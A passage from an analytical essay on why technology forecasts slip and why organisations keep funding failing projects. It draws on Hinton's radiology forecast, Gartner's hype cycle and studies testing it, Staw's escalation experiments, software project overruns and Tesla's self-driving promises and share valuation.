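Cyc's supporters made the same excuse, that the system was still too small, but its rules multiplied about thirtyfold without any jump that outsiders could see. Networks, given more computing power, got better at tasks that outsiders could score, and some paid for themselves while they were still unfashionable. By the late 1990s, banks were using networks from Yann LeCun's group at AT&T to read, by some estimates, a tenth or more of American cheques. Computing power also grew on a published schedule that outsiders could check. Chips went through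 about twenty doublings between 1969 and 2012, roughly a millionfold increase, so anyone who blamed slow computers could say when that excuse would no longer hold.

Neural networks are also the case everyone remembers, and nobody keeps a list of the written-off technologies that failed for good, so this history can't show how often a discredited approach recovers. It does suggest that a small budget is sensible for a stalled approach whose premise is untested, and a few institutions provided one. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, for example, began a modest programme for Hinton and like-minded researchers in 2004.

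### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's 2016 forecast failed in a different way. At a conference in Toronto, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The technical half of this has held up fairly well. In the Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, about 106,000 women had breast screening, half with the help of an AI system that decided which scans needed one reader and which needed two. Results published in 2025 showed that AI-supported screening detected 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists. In January 2026 the team reported on interval cancers, which are found between screenings because an earlier scan missed them or because they grew quickly. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women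 with AI and 1.76 without, so the reduction in readings had not led to more missed tumours.

Hinton's 2016 prediction was wrong about radiologists' jobs. Deena Mousa reported in a 2025 article for *Works in Progress* that American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places that year, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 per cent since 2016, to more than 400, according to *The New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He still thought he was right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

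The forecast's main error was misjudging how much of a radiologist's job is reading images, rather than getting the date wrong. An observational study of hospital radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. The rest went on tasks such as consulting other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI removed 44 per cent of the reading, as in Sweden, it would free about 16 per cent of a radiologist's day. A hospital that ordered a fifth more scans would need that time back. Even this estimate favours the forecast, because Swedish screening normally uses two readers per scan, while American screening usually uses one and so has less reading to cut.

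A medical school that accepted Hinton's whole statement in 2016 would have been right about the route but wrong to assume that demand for radiologists would fall. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so the first missing class would have been due in about 2022. With five classes of over a thousand each missing, the country would now have over 5,000 fewer radiologists in the middle of a shortage. A hospital that used the same forecast only to buy reading software would have done well, because its plan didn't depend on demand for doctors falling.

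This does not prove that radiologists' jobs are safe. Software that wrote whole reports and dealt with referring doctors would take over much of the remaining 64 per cent. Hinton stated a different premise, and a hospital can watch for such software separately.

### How accurate forecasts have been

Musk and Hinton are only two people, and both are famous partly for bold statements. For a larger sample, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) drew 95 dated forecasts of when machines would match human intelligence from a collection of 257 predictions about AI. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like older ones that had already failed.

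A clustered horizon is the group version of a slip rate near 1. If people in 1970 and people in 2010 both say "about twenty years", then forty years of research have not shortened the estimate. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular explanation, that forecasters pick a date just inside their own lifetimes, and found no support for it. Their sample includes only the predictions the collectors happened to find, and it leaves out people who think a date is unknowable, because they don't publish one. The study also couldn't measure accuracy in the usual sense, since most of the dates had not yet passed.

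Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) is more useful for forecasts whose dates have passed. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright asked a panel to judge the list, and it found that fewer than half had arrived on time. In computing and communications, though, the panel rated about 80 per cent of the forecasts as correct.

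Albright explained that steady, measurable trends drove those two fields, above all the falling cost of components. Kahn and Wiener could extrapolate from trends that engineers were already following. Forecasts that depended on a breakthrough, or on many people changing their habits, had no such trends to draw on. Driverless cars depend on cheap computing, but also on how they handle rare traffic events, which trend lines don't measure, and on what passengers will pay. It was a mistake to consider all these forecasts as credible as Moore's law. The panel's scores are uncertain because some of the 100 items were vague and the judges had to decide what counted.

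### Forecasts that are too slow

Forecast dates can also move earlier. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in the team's survey the previous year. The date had moved 13 years earlier in about fifteen months, a slip rate of roughly minus 10.

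Such a large jump is better evidence that the forecasts were unreliable than that research had advanced so much in a year. When the same survey asked some respondents about full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the forecast was 2116. A planner who treated either date as fixed would have been relying on the wording of a question. But ignoring the change between surveys would also have been a mistake, since the researchers were reacting to systems like ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys and did things many of them had not expected so soon.

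In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest in which the error was easier to measure, because the outcome was a number. Professional forecasters expected the best AI system to score about 13 per cent by June 2022 on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. It scored 50 per cent, roughly the level they had expected for 2025. By the end of 2024 the best models scored above 90 per cent.

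A plan can depend on a slow forecast as easily as on a fast one. If a plan assumes that no machine will do something before 2030, it is outdated once a machine does it. Anyone who planned San Francisco's taxi licences around Rodney Brooks's earliest date for driverless taxis, 2032, would have been eight years late. This error is harder to catch than Tesla's, because customers and reporters ask where the product is when an optimist's date passes, but a pessimist's forecast fails years before its date, when nobody has a reason to check it.

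## What studies of the hype cycle found

Many managers use the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995, to judge whether a technology that has missed its target dates will recover. The curve shows expectations of a new technology rising to a peak, collapsing, and then climbing back to a steady level. Researchers who compared the curve with the history of technologies found that most technologies did not follow it.

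### Gartner's curve

The idea of the hype cycle began with Howard Fosdick, who observed in a 1992 magazine article that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computer department. According to the cryptocurrency critic David Gerard, the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted Fosdick's graph for a 1995 report. Fenn later called the cycle "an observation we were seeing with technology", as quoted by the cartoon site Marketoonist (2022). Her colleague Mark Raskino told The Irish Times, in *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, that the names of the phases came from Fenn's reading of *The Lord of the Rings*.

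Gartner's fullest public account of the method is by Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*. The curve has five main phases:

1. **Technology trigger:** a breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, but usually there is nothing to buy.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations:** start-ups multiply, and the first products are expensive and need a lot of customising.
3. **Trough of disillusionment:** early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and many suppliers merge or close while others improve their products.
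4. **Slope of enlightenment:** buyers learn what the technology is good for. Adoption starts at under 5 per cent of the potential market.
5. **Plateau of productivity:** mainstream adoption begins, at about 30 per cent of the target audience.

In 2003, the hype cycle's vertical axis showed visibility and its horizontal axis showed maturity. On Gartner's current charts, the vertical axis shows expectations, and the horizontal axis relates them to the technology's proven value over time. None of these axes has a unit. Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where to place each technology. Linden and Fenn explain that the analysts rely mainly on the amount of hype early on and more on maturity later. A technology can be in two places at once, as speech recognition was in 2003, when it was on the slope of enlightenment in call centres and in the trough of disillusionment on desktop computers.

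Each technology also has a label estimating how long it will take to reach the plateau. SmartData Collective (2012) reported that the labels on the 2012 chart ranged from less than two years to more than ten, and included "obsolete before plateau". Like the carmakers' dates, the label is a forecast, but it covers a range of years. Linden and Fenn estimated that most technologies take five to eight years to go through the whole cycle, fast ones two to four, and slow ones one or two decades.

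### Two curves drawn as one

Linden and Fenn write that media speculation drives the first part of the curve, while better performance and growing adoption drive the second. Media speculation does not guarantee that performance will improve or adoption will grow. Gerard points out that Gartner's graph lacks the separate line Fosdick's had for how well the technology worked.

To see why the missing line matters, suppose we score press attention and usefulness each year on an arbitrary scale and add the two scores, which is roughly what a single curve does.

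| Year | Press attention | Usefulness | Total if the technology succeeds | Total if it never becomes useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| 6 | 10 | 35 | 45 | 10 |
| 7 | 5 | 60 | 65 | 5 |

The successful technology peaks, falls and recovers, while the failure reaches the same peak and keeps falling. In year 4 their totals are 55 and 50, so a manager who knows only that expectations have dropped by about half can't tell which one the firm owns. The usefulness column does separate them, and a manager can check usefulness directly by asking whether any customer depends on the product.

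### Tests of the curve

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, one of the main academic tests of the hype cycle, Steinert and Leifer (2010) followed 46 technologies through Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they also counted news articles to measure visibility and internet searches to measure users' interest. After comparing these counts with Gartner's method, they strongly criticised the method and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model, so that its analysts could calculate positions on the curve.

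Three technologies from one industry can't show how often the curve fails. But the complaint about the method applies to every chart, because without a formula, two analysts who disagree about a technology's position can't determine which of them is right.

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for evidence of the cycle. The records did not fit the model well, even though Gartner's analysts had chosen the technologies and placed them on the curve themselves. Dedehayir and Steinert proposed still looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within older models of how technologies develop and without assuming that each one leads to the next.

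The best-known count is in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which the venture capitalist Michael Mullany wrote after searching for a retrospective of Gartner's charts and finding none. He used the annual chart for emerging technologies, the one the press reproduces most often. Of the more than 200 technologies that had appeared on it, only a handful had moved along the curve more or less as drawn. TechRecipe's summary names four: cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink. Mullany found that about 50 technologies appeared in a single year and never again, and that roughly a fifth of those Gartner tracked for longer became obsolete before reaching any mainstream success.

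More than a hundred technologies outside those groups followed other paths. Some became ordinary without a visible crash. Smartphones first appeared on the slope in 2006, with no earlier peak. Others remained immature for years. Speech recognition was on the first chart in 1995 as a nearly finished technology, but took decades to mature.

Disappearance from Gartner's emerging-technologies chart is a poor measure of failure. Gartner (2025) says its analysts profile about 2,000 technologies a year and pick a short list for the chart. A technology can drop off because it failed, because it succeeded, because Gartner renamed it, or because Gartner replaced it with something newer. Mullany's count of 50 technologies that appeared only once therefore shows that the chart is unstable, but it doesn't show that those technologies failed.

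The Economist tried to follow the technologies themselves in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

Together, these estimates imply that about half of all technologies enter a trough, since the fifth that recover are four-tenths of those that enter one. Three in ten of all technologies enter one and stay there. The other half never go through the pattern, and many of them spread without a crash. The figures are rounded and depend on what counts as a breakthrough, but they would have to be very wrong for recovery to be the normal outcome. They also support the curve much more than Mullany's handful in 200, partly because The Economist did not require Gartner to have spotted the technology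 early.

### Driverless cars and generative AI on the charts

Driverless cars were at the peak of Gartner's emerging-technologies chart in 2015, labeled as five to ten years from the plateau. In 2018 Gartner split the entry in two, with Level 4 cars descending from the peak and Level 5 cars near the start of the curve. Both were labeled "more than 10 years". The expected date therefore moved from 2025 at the latest to 2028 at the earliest, a delay of at least three years over a three-year period, or a slip rate of at least 1.

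Gartner's analysts still did better than the carmakers. In 2018, Cruise was forecasting a commercial launch in 2019 and Ford was promising a driverless car for 2021, while Gartner's label correctly implied a long wait for mass adoption. The position on the curve was less useful. Driverless cars were missing from the 2020 edition, although Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix that October. They stayed on Gartner's separate AI chart, but readers of the more famous chart could easily have taken their absence as a judgment on the technology.

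To Gartner's credit, generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, appeared in one of its hype cycle reports in 2020, two years before the term became common, according to *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024). In 2023 it was at the peak with a label of two to five years, and Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) gave it the same label a year later. The 2023 label covers 2025 to 2028 and the 2024 label covers 2026 to 2029. The ranges overlap so much that a reader can't tell whether the forecast moved.

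BigDATAwire (2025) reported that generative AI had reached the trough by August 2025, with expectations cooling because companies were struggling to put it to good use. Yet in a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 71 per cent of respondents said their organisations regularly used generative AI in at least one part of the business. Linden and Fenn had put the start of the slope at under 5 per cent adoption and the start of the plateau at about 30 per cent. By adoption, then, generative AI had passed the threshold for the plateau before it entered the trough.

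Regular use in one department is a low bar, and many of those companies had yet to see a profit from it. The trough in 2025 therefore reflected managers' disappointment with their returns and indicated very little about how widely people used the technology. A manager who took the 2003 definitions literally would have expected a product with few users and failing suppliers.

Gartner (2026) changed its emphasis with the 2026 edition of the AI chart. In October, it reported that 17 per cent of organisations had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and that more than 60 per cent expected to within two years. It also expected companies to cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak controls. These forecasts are more useful to a planner than a position on the curve, because anyone can check them in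 2028 and they include cancelled projects.

### What happens to expectations after a disappointment

In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied the disappointment that follows hype by comparing three cases: internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. The shape of the hype varied a lot between them. They concluded that whether a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels, from single projects up to society's broad hopes, supported one another.

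Their later histories differ just as much. Most phone calls now travel over internet technology. Gene therapy was set back severely in 1999, when a teenage volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in an American trial, and US regulators did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. High-temperature superconductors, discovered in 1986, are still mostly confined to specialised equipment and have not reached everyday power lines. Gartner's website now gives three to five years as the usual time to move through the cycle. Anyone who abandoned gene therapy five years after the 1999 setback would have done so more than a decade before that approval.

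In *What happens after a hype?*, Ruef and Markard (2010) studied what companies did after excitement faded about stationary fuel cells, which generate electricity and heat inside a building. Press coverage in German-speaking countries peaked around 2001 and then fell sharply. Development work did not collapse. Some firms left, but others continued, partly because the broader hope of clean, local energy had survived the disappointment over particular products. Changes in press attention are therefore weak evidence of how much work is going on or whether a technology works.

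The fuel cells eventually found a market in Japan, where households have installed more than 400,000 with government subsidies. They are still rare elsewhere, so whether they reached the plateau depends on the country.

Vague promises survive disappointment better than precise ones. Belsunces Gonçalves, drawing on van Lente and colleagues, argues that a technology with many possible uses attracts many kinds of supporter, who can rename it or find it a new purpose when the original one fails. Supporters of a narrowly defined technology such as insulin can't do this if it fails to treat diabetes. A field's ability to recover may reflect how loosely people defined it.

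Linden and Fenn classed artificial intelligence as a "phoenix" technology, one that keeps cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment. They listed expert systems, which rely on hand-written rules, among the AI technologies of the 1980s that had shrunk to niche uses, though they thought these might re-emerge. AI did recover strongly over the following two decades, but neural networks drove the recovery. A company that had kept funding expert systems through the trough because it expected AI to come back would have lost its money, even though its forecast was correct.

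### Why managers wait out the trough

Gartner's curve always rises again after its decline. Analysts stop listing technologies that never recover, so every entry on the slope or plateau is a technology that did. Anyone who compares a struggling project with those entries will conclude that struggling projects succeed. Mullany made the same point about memory, noting that people are surrounded by the technologies that worked and forget the rest.

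The recovery predicted by the curve gives managers a reason to sit out any trough. Gerard describes cryptocurrency supporters using the curve as proof that a fall in interest was temporary, and notes that during the trough they have no evidence that their technology will recover. The curve makes every outdated vision look like a late one, in the terms used for Ford, because someone with a hype cycle chart can say that it is still too early, much as the supporters of Cyc could say that it was still too small.

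Suppose a company can keep a project alive for five years at $10 million a year, and the project will be worth $100 million if its technology recovers. A manager who treats recovery as certain expects to gain $50 million. At The Economist's rate of four recoveries in ten, the expected payoff is only $40 million, so the company should expect to lose $10 million. The company could reduce the loss by stopping early if the evidence stays bad, but a manager who is certain of recovery has no reason to look for that evidence.

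The calculation is still too optimistic because it assumes that the company recovers with the technology. Linden and Fenn themselves write that many suppliers close or merge in the trough. Robotaxis recovered after 2022, but Argo had shut down that year.

Gartner defends the curve as a guide to timing. Linden and Fenn warn against adopting a technology because it is fashionable and against dropping it because it has disappointed. They recommend other tools, such as scorecards, for choosing between projects. Gartner lists "hanging on too long" among the mistakes its charts should prevent. CIO Insight's *Don't Believe the (Tech) Hype* describes a process by Fenn and Raskino in which a company starts by deciding what is valuable to it, before considering any particular technology. Linden and Fenn wrote in 2003 that some technologies go extinct, although Gerard suggests that Gartner only recently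 admitted technologies can fail.

Gartner's wording does not consistently support this defence. An analyst in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* says that a technology "might" reach the plateau, but its 2025 page on emerging technologies describes realistic progress as following disappointment, without the "might". Linden and Fenn also allow for technologies that skip the peak, repeat the cycle, split in two, merge with others or stay in the trough for years as "ghosts". One of their ghosts in 2003 was video on demand, which Netflix began selling over the internet four years later. With so many exceptions, almost any technology's history fits the model, so fitting it is no reason to expect a technology to recover.

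The defence is strongest for buyers. A hospital or bank that waits while others find the faults in a new product loses little, and if the product never improves, it has spent almost nothing. Builders and their investors must pay for every year of waiting. When Ford closed Argo, it stopped being a builder and became a possible buyer, so it could wait. Farley said that the company would not necessarily have to create driverless technology itself.

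## Why organisations keep funding a failed assumption

Managers who expect every slump to be temporary have a reason to keep funding a project, but organisations often continue even when few of the people involved still expect success. Managers defend their own past choices, big projects seem nearly finished for years, customers have paid in advance for what the vision promised, and the share price may depend on that vision.

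None of this means that continuing is a mistake. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester treat persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one as separate errors, with different effects on how people handle the next project. The funders who gave up on neural networks quit too early. So each reason for persisting needs a test that a sound project would pass.

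### Defending one's own decision

The psychologist Barry Staw ran the founding experiment on escalation of commitment in 1976. He asked 240 business students to play the finance chief of a struggling company in a written case. Half chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get $10 million for research. The other half read that someone else had already chosen. Everyone then saw five more years of results. For some, the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and for the rest it was the reverse. Each student then split another $20 million between the divisions. The table gives the average amount that went to the division chosen earlier.

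| Who made the first choice | Chosen division did well | Chosen division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Somebody else | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

In Staw's 1976 experiment, business students divided $20 million between two company divisions, one of which had done badly after an earlier investment. Only students who had chosen that division themselves gave it clearly more than half. They gave it $3.64 million more than students who had inherited the same bad result. Staw concluded that people put in more money to justify their first decision.

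The case doesn't establish that giving more money to the failing division was a mistake. Even students with no earlier decision to defend gave slightly more research funding to a failing division than to a thriving one, perhaps because they thought the failing one needed the research more.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's case in Polish to 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants put more money into whichever product was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. Staw's students had to write a short justification of their first choice, but Białek and colleagues dropped this step because writing also improves memory of the details. If people escalate because they need to justify themselves, that step may have mattered.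 Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, also found no escalation, but they used only the condition in which Staw's effect had been strongest, so they had no comparison group.

FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in its online atlas of replications, lists one failed replication and one with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, partly supported Staw's findings. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that subjects reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves. Escalation of commitment probably exists in some conditions, but it is less dependable than its fame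 suggests.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, combined the published experiments on escalation, or continued investment in a failing project. On average, escalation was greater when people were personally responsible for the original choice, had stated a preference for it, had sunk costs in it or were close to completing the project. It was lower when they had information about what else the money could buy. Journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect, so the true effects may be smaller.

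Staw's result has a rival explanation. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, pointed out that people who choose a division usually like it, whereas people who inherit one are a mixture of supporters and doubters. If supporters gave the division $13 million and doubters gave it $6 million, a group that chose it would average $13 million and an evenly mixed group of inheritors $9.5 million. That is almost exactly what Staw found, and it does not require anyone to be defending a past decision. In the two 2009 experiments, inheritors who preferred the chosen option reinvested about as much as the people who had chosen it, and responsibility had no additional effect once the researchers controlled for preference. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, had already found that responsibility contributes to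 escalation but is not necessary for it.

Replacing managers should help if they keep funding a failing project to protect their reputations, but if they do it because they believe in the project, a successor who shares the belief will carry on. Evidence from banks favours replacement. A 1997 study by Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted larger write-offs of bad loans. But a new manager also has a selfish reason to write off a predecessor's loans, since the predecessor takes the blame and later results look better.

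Ford's record fits the preference explanation better than the self-protection one. Mark Fields made the Argo deal and left three months later. His successor, Jim Hackett, had no part in the deal and doubted the launch date, but he kept the project and brought in Volkswagen. General Motors is a counterexample to both explanations, because Mary Barra, its chief executive, bought Cruise and later stopped funding it.

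An organisation can test a project by giving the same figures to someone who neither made the funding decision nor argued for it. If the project is sound, that person should still be willing to fund it. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organisation and found support, under some conditions, for having different people make the first decision and later ones.

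### Projects that always look nearly finished

*Pulling the Plug*, a 1995 article by the information systems researcher Mark Keil, describes CONFIG, an expert system that a computer company was building to help its sales staff draw up error-free orders. CONFIG was closely related to XCON, which checked orders after the sale. The company kept the project going for more than a decade although the sales staff made little use of it. Keil attributed this to a combination of causes, including the project's expected payoff, its managers' attachment to it and the company's tolerance of slow progress.

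In *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai surveyed auditors of computer systems and estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of software projects escalate to some degree. They then tested four theories on the projects the auditors described. The theory that people push harder as the end seems closer best distinguished escalating projects from the rest. Auditors were good witnesses because they had not run the projects, but they were still looking back, and people who know that a project failed remember warning signs more easily.

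It is easy to confuse the feeling of being nearly finished with the effect of sunk costs. In a 1985 experiment by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, people imagined running an aircraft company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar could not detect. A competitor had just brought out a better one. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the last million. When the project had not yet begun, only 10 of 60 would have spent the same amount to start it. Wang and Keil set out to pool such experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (2005). Their fuller 2007 version covered 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for computing projects than for others.

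But the plane was also 90 per cent complete. In a 1993 study, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separately varied the money spent and the share of work completed. They found that decisions depended mainly on completion and that sunk cost had little effect. This makes the participants look more sensible, since the last tenth of a project may cost little to finish compared with what the product will earn.

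Software is different because nobody can see how much work remains. Suppose a finished system would be worth $60 million and its managers estimate that $10 million of work is left. They should continue. A year later they have spent the $10 million, and the estimate is still $10 million. If the estimate never falls, the same calculation will justify continuing every year. After six years the company has spent the full $60 million, though each decision to continue looked reasonable at the time.

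The remedy is to record each estimate of the remaining cost and compare it with the previous one, as with the slip rate for dates. On a sound project, the estimate falls by roughly the amount spent. If spending $10 million reduced it only from $10 million to $9 million, the project is moving at a tenth of the planned speed, and the remaining work will cost closer to $90 million than $9 million. A company should stop at that point, however complete the project looks.

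This test relies on honest estimates, and Keil's later work suggests that managers often don't get them. Andrew Snow, Keil and Linda Wallace (2007) surveyed project managers and found that they had slanted 60 per cent of their status reports. The slant was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

London's stock exchange had this problem with Taurus, a system for settling share trades without paper. According to *The Abilene Paradox of Escalation* (2004), a blog essay that draws on an article by Keil and Ramiro Montealegre, the exchange's chief executive wanted to stop the project but kept being told that all was well. He cancelled it in March 1993, after the exchange had spent about £75 million, and resigned the next day. The essay's title refers to a group that carries out a plan none of its members wants, because each assumes that the others do. That may partly explain what happened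 at Taurus, but staff who fear for their jobs would give the same assurances. The Bank of England then built a simpler system, CREST, which opened in 1996. Paperless settlement had been a reasonable goal, but the exchange's design for it failed.

### Promises that customers have already paid for

Ford could close Argo without owing drivers anything, because none had bought an Argo car. Tesla, however, sold self-driving software before it was ready. On 19 October 2016 it announced that every car it was making had the hardware needed for full self-driving at a safety level substantially greater than a human driver's. Buyers could pay $8,000 for the driver-assistance software and the self-driving package together. By 2022 the price had reached $15,000.

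The announcement included the premise that the computer and sensors already in the car would be enough, which is much easier to check than a date. Tesla has since changed the computer several times.

| Computer | In new cars from | What became of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 2 and 2.5 | October 2016 and August 2017 | Tesla replaced it free for buyers of the self-driving package |
| Hardware 3 | Spring 2019 | Musk said in January 2025 that package buyers would need a new computer |
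| Hardware 4, or AI4 | Early 2023 | Tesla says it is enough, and opened its Austin robotaxi service with it |

Hardware 3 was Tesla's own chip, and Musk told investors in April 2019 that the cars now had everything they needed for full self-driving except better software. He gave up that position on an earnings call in January 2025, saying that replacing the computers would be "painful and difficult, but we'll get it done" and that he was glad not many people had bought the Full Self-Driving package. He gave no date for the replacements. Tesla had also stopped fitting two of the original sensor types, radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, as it came to rely on cameras alone.

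The claim about Hardware 4 has better support, because cars with that computer carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, though only in small areas.

Buyers have sued Tesla, whose lawyers answered in a 2022 filing that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud". This is a legal version of the argument that a vision is late rather than outdated. It is a fair answer to complaints about missed dates, but a weaker one on the hardware claim, which was about cars Tesla was already building. In August 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed Californian buyers to sue as a group over both the hardware claim and the coast-to-coast drive that never took place. She did not decide whether Tesla had misled them. Owners in Australia have brought a similar case.

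In January 2023, Tesla said about 400,000 customers in the United States and Canada had bought the package. Nearly all of them had Hardware 3 or older. Replacing all their computers would cost about $800 million, assuming each costs $2,000 to supply and fit. Refunding $8,000 to each buyer would cost about $3.2 billion, most of a year's profit at Tesla's 2025 level. These are rough estimates of what Tesla might owe. The real bill would be smaller if many of those owners have since sold their cars, and larger once it includes other countries and later buyers.

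Tesla's debt to its buyers is not a sunk cost, because Tesla has not yet paid it. A company is right to count such a debt when deciding whether to continue, and it can make continuing worthwhile even when the original assumption has failed. While development continues, the company can say that it will eventually deliver, but if it gives up, all the buyers' claims fall due at once. Managers do harm when they keep the whole programme going to avoid admitting that one part of it was wrong, since they could compensate the buyers and still develop the cars.

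To tell a sound decision from a defensive one, an outsider can ask whether the company would make the same promise to a new customer today. Tesla no longer makes the promise it made in 2016, that cars built from then on would need only new software to drive themselves. It renamed the package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in 2024, and in February 2026 it stopped selling it outright and offered only a subscription, so customers now pay for what the software does each month. The 2016 premise failed, but Tesla's belief in cameras and learned software may still prove correct.

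### A share price that depends on the vision

Even the full refund would be small compared with Tesla's market value, which was about $1.5 trillion at the end of 2025. Admitting that the cars will never drive themselves would cost Tesla far more than the refund. In a 2022 interview, Musk said that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being "worth a lot of money or worth basically zero". Two years later, he told investors that anyone who doubted Tesla would solve it should not own the shares.

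Tesla earned $3.8 billion in 2025, and its shares sold for nearly 400 times that. Carmakers usually sell for far less than 25 times their profit. At 25 times profit, Tesla would have been worth $95 billion based on its 2025 earnings, or about $315 billion based on the $12.6 billion it earned in 2022, a much better year. Even using the higher figure, about four-fifths of the share price depended on businesses that Tesla had barely started, including robotaxis and humanoid robots.

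In June 2024, ARK Invest, a fund manager that owns Tesla shares, forecast a share price of about $2,600 in 2029 and attributed nearly 90 per cent of the company's value that year to robotaxis. ARK gains if other investors agree, so its model is poor evidence of what Tesla will earn, though it is better evidence that some shareholders value the company mainly for robotaxis.

A high share price gives a company advantages that it loses if it drops the vision. Tesla raised about $12 billion in 2020 by selling new shares. At a tenth of the price, it would have had to sell ten times as many to raise the same sum, leaving existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Staff paid in shares would also be worse off. Musk's 2025 pay package, which includes a target of a million robotaxis, pays nothing until Tesla's market value reaches $2 trillion.

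The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005) that when a company's shares cost more than its business can justify, managers can either let the price fall or try to look like the company investors imagine. His main example was Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001. By his estimate, it was worth about $30 billion when the market valued it at almost $70 billion, and its managers destroyed the sound business while defending the inflated valuation. Enron is an extreme example because its managers also committed fraud, but weaker pressure of the same kind would make it hard for any executive to announce that a central premise had failed.

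Tesla's shareholders can reasonably reply that they can buy the shares without thinking the vision will probably succeed. If the existing business is worth $300 billion and a successful worldwide robotaxi business would be worth $10 trillion, a 12 per cent chance of success gives an expected value of 300 + 0.12 × 10,000, or $1,500 billion, which was Tesla's market value at the end of 2025. An investor who owns many such long shots can afford to lose most of them.

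The argument is valid, but the answer changes a lot with the inputs. If the $10 trillion would arrive only in ten years, and investors want a 10 per cent annual return for waiting, it is worth about $3.9 trillion today. The chance of success then has to be 31 per cent to justify the same price. If the prize is also only half as large, the chance has to be 62 per cent, which is no longer a long shot. A supporter can always make the investment look worthwhile by assuming a bigger market.

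A sound valuation therefore has to state the chance of success and the market size, and bad news must be able to lower both. In this example, evidence that halved the chance from 12 to 6 per cent should reduce the company's value from $1,500 billion to $900 billion. An analyst who responds to each missed date by lowering the chance and raising the market size to keep the target price unchanged is no longer estimating the company's value.

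The price can also mislead people who own no shares. A city council would be wrong to conclude from a company's $1.5 trillion valuation that driverless cars are nearly certain to fill its streets, because on these figures the investment could make sense with a 12 per cent chance of success. The council cannot spread its risk as investors can, because it has only one road network to plan.

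## How companies have abandoned a vision

General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, although it had most of Tesla's reasons to keep paying for driverless cars. Its chief executive had made the original decision to fund them, the service had looked close to a full launch for years, and investors liked the idea. Uber, Ford and Apple had already given up on building their own driverless cars. The closest study of such an exit is by Robert Burgelman of Stanford, who traced how Intel left the memory-chip business in the 1980s.

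### General Motors and Cruise

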